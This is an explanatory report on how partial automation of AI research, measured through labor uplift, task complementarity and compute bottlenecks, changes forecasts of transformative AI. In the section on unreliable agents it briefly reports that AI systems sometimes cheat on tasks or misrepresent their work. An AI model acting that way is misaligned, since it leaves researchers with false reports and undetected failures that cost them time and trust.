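# How partial automation of AI research affects forecasts of transformative AI

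## What is partial automation of AI research, and why does it matter for forecasts?

Partial automation of AI research means that AI systems do some of the work of improving AI, while people do the rest or check the results. AI research here includes engineering, experiments, analysis and planning. Full automation would mean AI that does every research task at least as well as the human staff it would replace. AI companies are now well into partial automation. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August 2026, AI agents (systems that carry out tasks of many steps on a computer) ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every human workday in the company's research organization. People there still set the research priorities and judged which results to pursue.

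If current AI systems speed up AI research, more advanced systems will arrive sooner. A forecast that omits this speedup may set the date of transformative AI too late, and one that counts the speedup twice may set the date too early.

### Transformative AI

The forecasts in this report are about transformative AI, which would change the world about as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. The term comes from Karnofsky's *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2016), written as the grantmaker Open Philanthropy prepared to prioritize risks from advanced AI. By 2019 some scholars had adopted it, according to *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019).

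The term "transformative AI" describes effects on the world, while "artificial general intelligence" (a machine that can do any intellectual task a person can) and "superintelligence" describe abilities. The Alignment Forum's *Transformative AI* entry draws this contrast. An AI that excelled only at generating and testing scientific hypotheses could qualify as transformative if it sped up technology as much as the Industrial Revolution did. A highly capable model would change little if few people used it or if the law kept it out of most work.

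Karnofsky also offered a more detailed definition, which any one of three developments would satisfy. First, AI could become able to do, unaided, everything human scientists do in creating a technology that drives a transition of that size. Second, it could become able to do, at roughly human cost, the tasks that made up most full-time jobs in 2016 or earned over half of world wages. Third, an AI-centered technology such as surveillance or autonomous weapons could drive the transition itself. The first two concern what AI is able to do, whether or not anyone uses it that way, while the third concerns its actual effects. Karnofsky noted that neither definition strictly implies the other. A forecaster who names a year for transformative AI therefore has to say whether that is when AI gains certain abilities or when it transforms society.

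People are also confused about how large a change "transformative" implies. Open Philanthropy later reported that most newcomers misread the definition, perhaps because talk of a "4th industrial revolution" usually refers to something much smaller. *Defining and Unpacking Transformative AI* (2019) found that some writers used the term for change on the scale of electricity or the internal combustion engine. Forecasters who count a smaller change as transformative will give earlier dates, even if they expect the same progress in AI as everyone else.

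### What AI researchers do

To say how much of AI research AI can do, one needs a list of the work. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) supplies one, modeled on O\*NET, the database that breaks about 1,000 American occupations into tasks. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, sorted more than sixty tasks into six phases. Take a lab that wants to try "sparse attention", a cheaper version of the mechanism by which a language model relates the words of a text to one another. Its work would run roughly as follows:

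- Decide: managers and researchers choose to spend staff time and computing power on this idea and not another, and later whether to go on with it.
- Design: researchers work out the idea and write the engineering specification.
- Build: they write the code and assemble the data.
- Run: they train and test the models and keep the hardware working. This phase also includes serving finished models to users.
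- Analyze: they compare the results with those of an ordinary model and judge whether the gain is real.
- Communicate: they report the findings, give feedback and record what the team decided.

These phases take very different amounts of time. In *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D*, Owen (2024) asked eight researchers about their work. Their accounts suggested that forming hypotheses and planning are fairly quick, while coding and debugging take much longer, even for senior researchers. One researcher had spent at least a month implementing variants of sparse attention. AI that writes code can save a lot of time without affecting the choice of what to build.

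OpenAI's records are consistent with this. The company sorted its agents' output by Epoch AI's taxonomy and found growth in every category between January and August 2026, but high-level planning remained a minimal fraction of the output. The measure counts text, and a plan takes fewer words than a program, so it may understate how much the agents contribute to planning.

Research labor is also only one input to AI progress. Researchers need experiment compute, the computing power they use to test ideas. Labor and experiment compute together produce better algorithms, which here include model designs, training methods and ways of preparing data. The lab then applies those algorithms using training compute, the computing power used to make the model itself.

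Forecasters often combine the last two into one quantity, effective compute, which is training computation multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it. If a lab triples its training computation and its new algorithms need half as much computation for the same result, effective compute rises sixfold. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) cites an Epoch AI estimate that the training efficiency of language models doubled about every eight months from 2012 to 2023, with a plausible range of five to fourteen months.

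AI assistance adds to the labor that goes into AI research. It can help researchers use their chips better, but it does not give them more chips in the short term.

### Tasks AI cannot do, and tasks it does unreliably

Automation can be partial because AI covers only some tasks. An assistant might write all of a lab's experiment code but be no help in choosing the experiments. As AI gets better at the tasks it covers, researchers spend more of their time on the remaining tasks, which eventually limit how fast research goes. OpenAI expects the least automatable tasks in its own research to take a larger share of researchers' effort and become the important bottlenecks.

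Automation can also be partial because AI attempts a task but fails often enough that somebody has to check its work. One of Owen's interviewees gave the example of a researcher asking an agent to implement a method from a paper and test it. If the agent reports failure, the researcher has to go back over the work to tell whether the method doesn't work or the agent made a mistake. If an agent fails one time in ten and doesn't flag the failure, a careful user has to check all ten results. In OpenAI's data from the first half of 2026 and a little after, more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours still involved at least one human intervention.

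The difference between tasks that AI does unreliably and tasks that it cannot do at all matters for forecasts. If AI becomes more reliable at tasks it already attempts, people can quickly cut the time they spend checking its work, once they trust the results. But people must still do the tasks that AI cannot do, however good it becomes at everything else. Epoch AI combines both limitations in one rating scale, which runs from 0 (AI adds nothing) to 5 (AI works end to end with little or no human involvement). At 3, AI does large parts of the task, and a person makes the decisions and combines the parts. At 4, AI completes most of the task, and a person supervises, corrects and approves the work. Epoch AI acknowledges that the ratings are its researchers' subjective judgments, and they do not by themselves measure how much faster research goes.

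### Labor uplift and the progress multiplier

Labor uplift is how many times faster researchers would have to do every task, without AI, to get as much done as they do with it. For example, suppose a bookkeeper spends half of each day adding figures and half talking to clients. A spreadsheet makes the adding almost instant, so the bookkeeper can serve twice as many clients. The labor uplift is 2, even if the spreadsheet adds a thousand times faster than a person, because the bookkeeper could have served as many clients without it by doing both tasks twice as fast.

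Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* defines an AI company's labor uplift through a hypothetical trade. The company would give up all AI assistance, and in return its technical staff would work four hours in every hour that passes, with no burnout. If the company would be indifferent to this trade, its labor uplift is 4. The post responded to a productivity survey that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published with its Mythos Preview model in April 2026.

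The increase in value people create with AI is a stricter measure of its effect than the time it saves on the tasks they give it, because access to AI changes which tasks people choose. A researcher may use AI to quickly build an interactive dashboard that would have taken far longer by hand. The time saved looks large even if the dashboard adds little to the research. For this reason, METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI systems, asked 349 technical workers how much more value they created with AI.

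Labor uplift in this sense is serial, meaning that everyone works faster. Kwa (2026) distinguishes it from parallel uplift, which is how many times more workers would be needed to match the AI's help. Redwood Research rates a given parallel uplift as much less useful than the same serial one. Extra workers have to coordinate, and many research steps can't start until the previous one is finished. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, compares a serial uplift of 10 to a "time warp bubble" in which each researcher lives through ten days for every day outside. Having ten times as many researchers would achieve much less. For the same reason, OpenAI's figure of 3.1 agent-workdays per human workday does not translate into an uplift of 3 or 4. The figure also counts hours of running time, and an hour of an agent's work may be worth more or less than an hour of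 a researcher's.

The progress multiplier is the pace of AI progress with AI help divided by the pace without it. It can differ from labor uplift, as a bakery shows. Suppose the bakers learn to do all their work twice as fast, but the oven stays the same. They leave the oven empty less often and spoil fewer batches, so output rises from 100 loaves a day to 130. Labor uplift is 2, but the multiplier is 1.3.

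Experiments need compute, so researchers who think and code twice as fast cannot run twice as many large experiments on the same chips. Part of AI progress also comes from larger training runs, which faster researchers would not speed up. Accounting for both effects, Redwood Research guessed that a labor uplift of 4 would make AI progress about 1.75 times faster. Cotra estimated that doubling the pace of progress would initially take a labor uplift of roughly 4 to 9. Both estimates depend on disputed assumptions about how much weight to give labor and computing power.

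Labor still matters when the stock of chips is fixed. In *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, Greenblatt and Lifland imagine a lab with the same total computing power as today's labs but fewer researchers and much less working time. They argue that anyone who expects this lab to make substantially less progress should expect much more progress from a lab with many fast automated researchers. The argument is suggestive, but it does not settle the size of the gain, because a lab could do badly with too few researchers and still gain little from adding more once it has plenty.

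### The feedback loop

Help with research differs from help with bookkeeping because the product of the research is the helper. In plain steps:

1. A lab trains a model and gives it to its own researchers.
2. With its help, they test ideas sooner, fix faults faster and waste fewer experiments.
3. They find better algorithms earlier than they otherwise would have, and the lab uses them to train a better model.
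4. The better model takes on more research tasks, or does the old ones more reliably, and the next round starts from there.

AI companies often call this recursive self-improvement, or RSI. The four steps don't require full automation. The loop can continue while people do some of the work, though their share limits its speed. Much of the literature nevertheless starts with full automation. Forethought examines whether AI that could do all the research could make progress faster and faster without added hardware, a "software intelligence explosion". The answer depends on whether AI's ability grows faster than the difficulty of finding new ideas. Both are already growing under partial automation, and Epoch AI notes that an intelligence explosion could, on some definitions, "start" well before AI research is fully automatic.

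### Three ways to treat partial help in a forecast

Suppose a lab without AI help would need four more years to reach some milestone. A constant progress multiplier of 1.5 would cut the wait to two years and eight months. A multiplier of 1.05 would shorten it by just over two months, far less than the usual uncertainty in such a forecast. Forecasters disagree about which multiplier is more realistic, and about whether the four-year estimate already includes some of the help from AI.

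The view that partial automation helps too little to matter has become harder to hold. In 2024, one of Owen's interviewees called a productivity gain of 20 to 50 percent over the next five years an extremely optimistic upper bound. In the first half of 2026, Todd argued in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that researchers were noticeably more productive, but probably not by enough for a large acceleration. Later in 2026, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* estimated that capabilities progress at Anthropic was about twice as fast as before and, with less confidence, attributed most of the increase to AI. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) compared this with the speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times that Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, had expected for the year.

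Other forecasters can accept that AI help is real but argue that past trends already include it. Epoch AI calls extending a trend line the "bread and butter" of AI forecasting, and researchers were already using AI tools during the recent part of those trends, so adding the full effect of AI help on top would count part of it twice. If the trend behind the four-year estimate already reflects a multiplier of 1.1, a rise to 1.5 speeds up progress by a factor of about 1.36, and the wait falls to about two years and eleven months. But extending the trend assumes that AI help will keep growing as it did before, so the forecast will underestimate progress if that help grows faster.

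The remaining position is that a forecast must model partial automation explicitly, with separate estimates of how it grows and how much progress it produces. In May, METR (2026) criticized Anthropic's February risk report on related grounds, saying its argument overlooked that AI research might accelerate substantially before full automation.

An explicit treatment also has to separate two reasons for changing a forecast date: labor uplift speeds up progress, and it is evidence of how far AI has already come. Redwood Research's post, for example, forecasts the arrival of an Automated Coder, the point at which a lab would rather lose its human software engineers than its coding AIs. The author's median wait would fall from four years to about 1.3 if Anthropic's labor uplift really were 4. Almost all of that reduction comes from inferring that AI is further along than it had seemed, rather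 than from faster progress afterwards.

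## How much faster does research labor become when only some tasks are automated?

Labor uplift depends on how much of researchers' work AI speeds up and on how large the speed-up is. Amdahl's law, a formula from computer engineering, combines the two. If AI makes people s times faster at tasks that take a share f of their working time, then

uplift = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

Suppose a researcher spends half of a ten-hour day coding, and AI makes coding ten times faster. The coding now takes half an hour and the rest of the work still takes five hours, for a total of 5.5 hours. The uplift is therefore about 1.8.

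The other five hours remain however fast the coding becomes. Automating a fraction f of the work can multiply output by at most 1/(1 − f), so automating half can at most double it, and automating 90 percent can at most multiply it by ten. In *Couldn’t the Amdahl’s Law argument work in the opposite direction*, an online discussion of AI timelines, one contributor applied this limit to AI research. If the activities that AI barely helps with make up 1 percent of the workload, the contributor argued, progress can speed up at most a hundredfold.

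The law also limits the gain from tools that speed up only a small part of the work. Blekhman, in *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)*, gives the example of a project in which reviewing the literature and forming hypotheses take 5 percent of the timeline. Doing both a hundred times faster shortens the project by less than 5 percent. But a project's timeline includes months of waiting, such as for peer review, when a researcher can work on something else. For labor uplift, f has to be the share of working time that the tools speed up, which could be large in AI research because coding and debugging take so long.

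### How people shift their time

Amdahl's law assumes that people keep doing the same mix of tasks. *Modernizing Amdahl's Law* (2026) argues that a fixed split between the parts of a job doesn't describe modern computers. It describes people even less well. When coding takes less effort, researchers write more tests, run more analyses and build tools they would otherwise have done without. Anthropic surveyed its own engineers and researchers and found that 27 percent of their Claude-assisted work consisted of tasks they would not have done otherwise. They reported spending slightly less time on each type of task while producing considerably more.

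The value of this shift depends on how well extra code can make up for a shortage of other work. Economists measure that with the elasticity of substitution, sigma (σ). If the time cost of code falls by 1 percent relative to other work, people who allocate their time well will raise the ratio of code to other work by about σ percent. The general formula for uplift is

uplift = [f s^(σ − 1) + (1 − f)]^(1/(σ − 1))

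Here f is the share of time that the automated tasks took before AI. The formula assumes that people divide their time as productively as they can, both before and after AI arrives.

At σ = 0, tasks must be done in fixed proportions, as a bicycle needs two wheels for every frame, and the formula reduces to Amdahl's law. Between 0 and 1, the tasks are complements, so extra code helps somewhat, but the scarcer kind of work limits output. At σ = 1, the formula would divide by zero, but its value approaches s^f as σ approaches 1. Above 1, the tasks are substitutes, and people can get most of what they want by doing more of the tasks that take the least time. As σ becomes very large, uplift approaches s.

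If AI makes half the work ten times faster, the results are:

| σ | Uplift | Share of time then spent on the faster tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.8 | 9% |
| 0.5 | 2.3 | 24% |
| 1 | 3.2 | 50% |
| 2 | 5.5 | 91% |

When the tasks are complements, researchers respond to faster coding by spending less time on it, because they soon have enough code and need more of everything else. The estimated uplift therefore depends on whether f was measured before or after AI arrived, a problem Cunningham (2026) raises in *LLM Time-Saving and Demand Theory*. At σ = 0.5, a survey taken after AI arrived would find that coding took 24 percent of working time. Putting that figure into Amdahl's law would give an uplift of 1.3, when the true uplift is 2.3.

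For small speed-ups, σ hardly matters. If AI makes half the work 10 percent faster, uplift is about 1.05 whether σ is 0 or 2. This follows from Hulten's theorem, by which the first small gain in efficiency raises total output by the size of the gain multiplied by the share of the work it affects. Forecasters with very different views of σ can therefore agree on the uplift from AI that helps a little and still disagree widely on the uplift from AI that makes coding ten times faster.

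Uplift can also be bounded without knowing σ. Cunningham and Whitfill (2026), in *Formal Uplift*, show that the gain in value is at least the speed-up on people's old tasks and at most the speed-up on their new ones. METR (2026) gives the example of a document that takes an hour with or without AI, and a code change that takes five hours without AI and one hour with it. Suppose an engineer used to produce five documents and one code change in ten hours. With AI, that work takes six hours, a speed-up of 1.7. If the engineer now spends the ten hours producing five documents and five code changes, the same output would take 30 hours without AI, a speed-up of 3. The gain in value is therefore between 1.7 and 3, and it is 2.2 if σ = 1. The more AI changes how long tasks take relative to one another, the further apart the bounds are.

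Amdahl's law gives the lower bound. For a given speed-up, it understates the gain to people who choose their tasks well, since they could always have kept their old mix of tasks. The upper bound can be badly misleading when people take on what Cunningham and Whitfill call "Cadillac tasks", such as the dashboard in the earlier example.

### Agents that sometimes fail

These formulas take the speed-up s as given. When an agent is unreliable, s depends on how often it succeeds and how long people take to check its work.

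Suppose a task takes a person four hours and an agent completes it half the time. The person needs half an hour to check the result and, if the agent failed, does the task from scratch. The person spends an average of 0.5 + 0.5 × 4 = 2.5 hours, so the speed-up is 1.6. More generally, if the task takes a person T hours, checking takes c hours and the agent succeeds with probability p, the average time is c + (1 − p)T. The agent's running time doesn't count as long as the person has other work to do in the meantime.

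For the four-hour task, the speed-up varies as follows:

| Time to check | 25% success | 50% success | 75% success | 90% success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half an hour | 1.1 | 1.6 | 2.7 | 4.4 |
| One hour | 1.0 | 1.3 | 2.0 | 2.9 |
| Two hours | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.3 | 1.7 |

Delegating a task saves time only if the agent's success rate is higher than the checking time divided by the time a person would take to do the task. For a four-hour task, the agent has to succeed more than one time in eight if checking takes half an hour, and more than half the time if checking takes two hours. At low success rates, most of the time people spend goes to redoing failed work, but at 90 percent success with a half-hour check, most of it goes to checking. Even an agent that never failed would make the work only eight times faster until people trusted it enough to check less.

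The calculation is too pessimistic in one respect, because people can send failed work back to the agent. If every attempt had an independent 50 percent chance of success, the person would need two half-hour checks on average, and the speed-up would be 4. But an agent that failed because the task was too hard for it will probably fail again.

This estimate is too optimistic because it assumes that the check catches every failure. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) reports that AI systems sometimes cheat on tasks or misrepresent their work. Suppose one failure in five gets past the check, and each of these later takes 19 hours to find and repair. The four-hour task then takes four hours on average again, so automation saves no time. Allowing for failure can change a forecast considerably. According to The Decoder, Anthropic halved its forecast of AI's effect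 on productivity after analyzing how often Claude failed in real use.

The uplift for the whole job is smaller than the speed-up on delegated tasks. If the agent with the 1.6 speed-up handles half of a researcher's work, Amdahl's law gives an uplift of 1.2. Raising the agent's success rate from 50 to 90 percent brings the uplift to 1.6, and perfect reliability brings it to 1.8. Beyond that, the researcher gains much more from delegating new kinds of tasks than from further speeding up the old ones.

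### Why the last tasks matter most

The same increase in automation can have a small effect when few tasks are automated and a very large effect when almost all are. The next table shows the uplift when AI does its share of the work a hundred times faster than people.

| σ | 50% automated | 90% automated | 99% automated | 100% automated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0 | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |
| 0.5 | 3.3 | 28 | 84 | 100 |
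| 1 | 10 | 63 | 95 | 100 |
| 2 | 51 | 90 | 99 | 100 |

If tasks are substitutes, automating the first half of the work yields about half the possible gain. If researchers need the tasks in fixed proportions, automating the first half only doubles output. Automating the final 1 percent also doubles it, because by then the 1 percent that people still do takes about as long as everything else combined. In that case, a forecaster who sees modest uplift at 50 percent automation and extrapolates linearly will miss most of the later increase.

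Available evidence suggests that research tasks are complements. Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, cites a study by Ahmadpoor and Jones that examined hundreds of scientific and technological fields separately and found that the inputs to research were complements in every one. The median estimate corresponds to a σ of about 0.5, but the study compared teams of people and did not vary what machines could do. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, uses 0.61 as a baseline and notes that models of AI-driven growth use values between 0.5 and 0.67. Those values draw on estimates of how easily capital replaces labor across the economy. Nobody has measured σ directly for the tasks of an AI lab, so Tadepalli tests a range from 0 to 0.83.

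Whenever σ is below 1, uplift has a ceiling of (1 − f)^(−1/(1 − σ)), even if AI becomes infinitely fast at its share of the work. With half the work automated, the ceiling is 2 under Amdahl's law, 4 if σ is 0.5 and about 6 if σ is 0.61. With 90 percent automated, the ceilings are 10, 100 and roughly 370. A forecaster who applies Amdahl's law literally could therefore set the limit far too low. But an actual lab would stay well below the higher ceilings, because its AI is not infinitely fast.

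The share of tasks that machines can do therefore tends to matter more than how productive they are at those tasks. Jones considers a field in which machines already do half the research tasks and account for a third of spending, with σ equal to 0.5. If those machines became infinitely productive but took on no new tasks, research would progress 2.25 times faster for the same budget. If they also took over a quarter of the human tasks, research would progress 4 times faster, and if they took over 90 percent, 225 times faster. A tenfold acceleration requires machines to take over about half of the human tasks, however productive they are. To reach it, they need to become about 100 times more productive if they take over 60 percent of the human tasks, or about ten times if they take over 80 percent.

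Tadepalli objects that models which add up all research effort into a single quantity make it too easy for large numbers of AI workers to make up for missing abilities. Such models imply that enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Adding more students will not help if they cannot do some essential part of Radford's work at all.

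Partial automation can also produce a burst of progress that later stalls. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) consider an AI system that uses compute for two processes, only one of which AI helps to improve. As that process needs less compute, it accounts for a shrinking share of the total, so improving it further achieves little. Progress can then slow unless AI starts helping with the other process. They expect AI to help most with work whose results people can check easily, such as making a finished model run more efficiently, and to help less with designing new model architectures. Rapid gains in easily checked work are therefore weak evidence that gains in architecture design will follow.

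### Can researchers redesign their work around AI?

The case for a low ceiling depends on research tasks staying much as they are today. But researchers could reorganize their work so that AI does more of it, and they already have some ways to do so.

Researchers can break long tasks into short ones. In a model by Toby Ord that Tadepalli draws on, an agent has a constant chance of failing for every unit of time the task would take a person. An agent that completes half of four-hour tasks would then complete 84 percent of one-hour tasks. Suppose a researcher divides a four-hour task into four one-hour parts and checks each in seven and a half minutes. The average total time falls from 2.5 hours to 1.1, and the speed-up rises from 1.6 to 3.5. But if each part needs a half-hour check, the total is 2.6 hours, slightly longer than if the task had not been divided.

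Data from real use fit this account. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 4.5, since overtaken by newer models, succeeded half the time on tasks of about 3.5 hours when customers' software called it directly. In the chat application, where people can split a task into steps and correct mistakes, the figure was about 19 hours. Some of the difference arises because people bring Claude tasks they expect it to manage.

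Researchers can also automate more of their work by substituting execution for judgment. A team that struggles to pick the best of ten ideas could have agents build and test all ten. If changes like this raised the automated share of the work from 50 to 70 percent, with AI ten times faster at its share, uplift under Amdahl's law would rise from 1.8 to 2.7. But testing ten ideas takes more computing power than testing one, and a lab may not have it to spare. Conversely, the contributor who proposed the hundredfold limit conceded that an AI with a superhuman ability to choose experiments could partly make up for slow execution.

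Parallel computing offers a precedent for redesign. Gustafson's law, a counterpart to Amdahl's, describes what happens when people with more processors take on larger problems instead of finishing the old ones sooner. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) applies it to AI agents and concludes that extra agents let people get through many more routine problems in the same time but do not speed up the novel parts of a project, which one person has to think through step by step. Output could then grow much faster than the number of new ideas.

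The history of computing in science is a fairer test, because scientists have had decades to adapt. Jones points out that the matrix calculation for a large statistical regression would take a lifetime by hand but takes a computer a minute. Economists now run far more regressions, yet understanding of the economy has not advanced nearly as fast. In particle physics, computers transformed key tasks, but people kept doing a large share of the important ones. New tools can also create new work for people.

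These precedents count against the idea that redesign removes bottlenecks, but the machines involved did a narrow set of tasks. Current AI systems can attempt writing, coding, analysis and some planning, so researchers have many more ways to work around whatever AI does badly. When a lab adopts a new model, Amdahl's law is a reasonable guide to how much sooner it will finish projects already under way. Over the following year or two, the lab can redesign its work by choosing projects that suit the model, which makes a higher σ more realistic.

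## How far does limited computing power hold back faster researchers?

AI researchers can rarely tell by reasoning alone whether an idea will work. To test a new training method, they train one model with it and one without, then compare the results. Each experiment occupies chips for hours, days or weeks, and a lab has a limited number of chips.

Suppose a team's chips can run ten experiments a week, and its researchers prepare ten. With AI help, they can prepare twenty. They can't run all twenty at full size, but they can pick the ten most promising, find more bugs before a run starts, and shrink some experiments so more fit on the chips. Research speeds up, but by less than a factor of two.

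Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) reports interviews with five researchers from leading AI companies, who considered a lab that had replaced each employee with 30 digital copies, each thinking 30 times faster. The interviews suggested that compute for experiments would probably still hold back progress, even with 900 times as much cognitive labor.

### Greenblatt's rule of thumb

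In the Redwood Research post on Mythos, Ryan Greenblatt proposes a rough formula for the combined effect of labor and chips:

research speed = labor speed^0.55 × compute^0.45

Labor speed means the labor uplift, and compute means the lab's experiment compute relative to its starting level. Research goes twice as fast if both double, but only 1.46 times as fast if labor speed alone doubles. With compute fixed, doubling research speed takes a labor uplift of 2^(1/0.55), or about 3.5.

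Research speed here means the pace of algorithmic progress. Greenblatt attributes about a third of AI progress to larger training runs, so doubling the overall pace of AI progress would require research speed to increase to 2.5 times its current level. That takes a labor uplift of about 5.3.

Greenblatt guessed these exponents and also finds 0.7 or 0.3 somewhat plausible for labor. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, a post for Epoch AI, Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill instead estimated the exponents from how labs divide their research budgets. If a lab in a competitive market spends its money well, compute's share of its research budget will equal compute's exponent. They guessed that this share was between 59 and 75 percent, with a central figure of 67 percent, which leaves about 0.33 for labor. This labor exponent could be too low if labs would like to hire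 more good researchers at current pay but can't find them.

| Exponent on labor | Uplift needed to double research speed | Uplift needed to double AI progress overall |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 2.7 | 3.7 |
| 0.55 | 3.5 | 5.3 |
| 0.33 | 8 | 16 |
| 0.3 | 10 | 21 |

Some forecasters give labor even less weight. Anthropic estimated that doubling overall progress would take roughly ten times the uplift it observed with Mythos Preview. If the observed uplift was the fourfold figure from its staff survey, the required uplift would be about 40, which corresponds to a labor exponent of only 0.25. Greenblatt was very skeptical of this estimate and noted that the AI Futures Project's model implied a figure of about 8. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) includes experiment compute but not labor in its equation for algorithmic progress, so faster researchers would make no difference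 to its forecast.

Greenblatt offers the formula only for changes of less than about thirtyfold. The formula also describes research effort at a given moment and doesn't account for good ideas becoming harder to find.

In practice, labs keep adding chips. Kwa says compute is tripling every year, which by Greenblatt's formula speeds up research by a factor of about 1.6 a year. If compute grew eightfold over two years while labor uplift reached 3.5, research would go 5.1 times as fast as at the start. AI help would account for only a factor of 2, because the lab would have bought the chips anyway. A forecast that extends past trends already assumes that compute will keep growing, so it should add only the factor of 2, reduced by any AI help already included in the trend.

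### What happens if chips are hard to replace

Greenblatt's formula sets σ, here the elasticity of substitution between labor and compute, at 1. A lower value caps the gain, as it does with research tasks. The next table shows how much faster research goes on a fixed stock of chips if labor and compute have equal weight.

| σ | Labor uplift 2 | Labor uplift 4 | Labor uplift 10 | Labor uplift 100 | Ceiling |
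|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.3 | 1.6 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.71 | 1.4 | 1.8 | 2.4 | 3.9 | 5.7 |
| 0.83 | 1.4 | 1.9 | 2.8 | 6.0 | 32 |
| 1 | 1.4 | 2.0 | 3.2 | 10 | none |
| 2.58 | 1.5 | 2.3 | 4.6 | 35 | none |

These ceilings are lower than the ones for research tasks at the same σ, because researchers can move their time between tasks but can't use it to get more chips.

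The exact value of σ matters less under partial automation than under full automation. With a labor uplift of 4, research goes 1.6 times as fast if σ is 0.5 and twice as fast if σ is 1. With an uplift of 100, which would probably require full automation, it goes twice as fast if σ is 0.5 and 10 times as fast if σ is 1. A forecast for the next year or two therefore doesn't need a precise estimate of σ, unless σ might be close to zero.

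### Evidence from four labs

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) contains the first empirical estimate of σ for leading AI labs. Its data cover OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Each of the 27 observations covers one lab in one year, and most come from DeepMind and OpenAI.

Whitfill and Wu's method relies on how labs respond to prices. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages over the period. If its relative price halves, a lab with a σ of 0 keeps the same amount of research compute per employee, a lab with a σ of 1 doubles it, and a lab with a σ of 2.58 raises it sixfold. They assumed that each lab chose the cheapest mix of staff and compute for the research it wanted to do, and that AI contributed no research labor before 2025.

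They estimated two versions of the model. In the raw-compute version, research depends on staff and total research compute. This version gave a σ of 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34, which rose to 0.66 once they allowed for errors in the data. By this estimate, labs can easily make up for a shortage of chips with more labor.

In the frontier-experiments version, research depends on staff and the number of experiments a lab can run near the size of its largest models. As those models grow, the same chips allow fewer such experiments. This version estimated σ at −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18, or 0.42 after allowing for errors in the data. A negative σ is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra labor achieves nothing without extra experiments.

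The two versions disagree because raw compute got cheaper relative to wages, while frontier experiments got more expensive as models grew faster than the price of computation fell. In both versions, labs spent a growing share of their research money on the input other than staff. If that input is raw compute, the growing share implies that labs were using it in place of staff as it got cheaper. If the input is frontier experiments, labs were spending a larger share on them despite their rising price, which implies that they had no good replacement.

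Whitfill and Wu had better data for the raw-compute version. But controlling for the size of training runs changed the estimate enormously, which should not have happened if that version were correct.

The data are weak for both versions. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they relied on a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024, and applied that ratio to every lab in every year. This weakens the frontier-experiments version most, because it makes the number of frontier experiments a lab could run constant. Training compute then appears on both sides of the regression, so the version's close fit to the data is partly automatic.

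The headcounts combine researchers with operations and product staff. The wage data come from company accounts for DeepMind up to 2023 and for OpenAI from 2016 to 2018, and from job advertisements, salary websites and news reports where accounts were missing.

The gap between the versions remained when Whitfill and Wu left out 2024 or used only DeepMind's data. But one of their checks changes the raw-compute result more than they acknowledge. More efficient algorithms let a lab run more experiments on each chip, so the effective price of research compute falls faster than the rental price. Adjusting for this reduced σ from 2.58 to 0.89, with a standard error of 0.10. They call the result qualitatively similar, but 0.89 is below 1 and, with equal weights, implies a ceiling of roughly 300, whereas 2.58 implies no ceiling.

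The study also treats all labor as alike, so its estimates concern the value of hiring more people. AI help also makes existing researchers faster, and labs' past hiring shows little about the value of that speedup. The study therefore rules out very few of the values in the table.

Better evidence would have to come from experiments or from the labs, which may already hold useful records. Ho and Whitfill suggest giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and measuring how much they discover, which would remove most of the guesswork about prices. In Forethought's *Bottlenecks to an Intelligence Explosion in a Data Centre* (2026), James Tillman and Tom Davidson discuss the case for publishing the data that would settle these questions, and why those data are inside AI companies.

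### The manufacturing analogy and Davidson's replies

Before Whitfill and Wu's study, Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* used other industries as a guide. It argues that research needs both thought and experimental data, and that neither can fully replace the other. If so, AI researchers could speed up software progress only until they ran short of compute. After that, somebody would have to do the physical work of making and installing more chips.

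The post cites an estimate by Oberfield and Raval that σ between labor and capital in American manufacturing is 0.7. It argues that a value this low would end a software-only acceleration before efficiency had improved tenfold. It also notes that, of the software fields studied, AI has had both the fastest growth in experiment compute and the fastest software progress, each about three- to fourfold a year. Finally, software libraries and coding tools have automated much of the programming in research for decades without causing an explosion of progress.

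Epoch AI concedes that all this evidence is of low quality. The matching growth rates are especially hard to interpret because labs expanded their research staff and their compute at the same time. The history of programming tools is more relevant to how well one research task can replace another than to whether thought can replace experiments.

In a reply, Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Davidson calculates that the manufacturing figure implies that unlimited numbers of superintelligent researchers could make software progress at most six times faster on today's chips. Davidson considers any limit below tenfold implausible and thinks σ is most likely between 0.83 and 1.

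Part of this case is that the manufacturing estimates don't fit the question. They typically come from settings where the ratio of labor to capital varied by about a factor of two, while full automation could raise it by several orders of magnitude. They also measure the effect of more workers, not smarter or faster ones. Estimates over longer periods tend to give a higher σ, perhaps because firms have time to find production methods that suit their new mix of inputs. Fast-thinking AI researchers might adjust in days or weeks.

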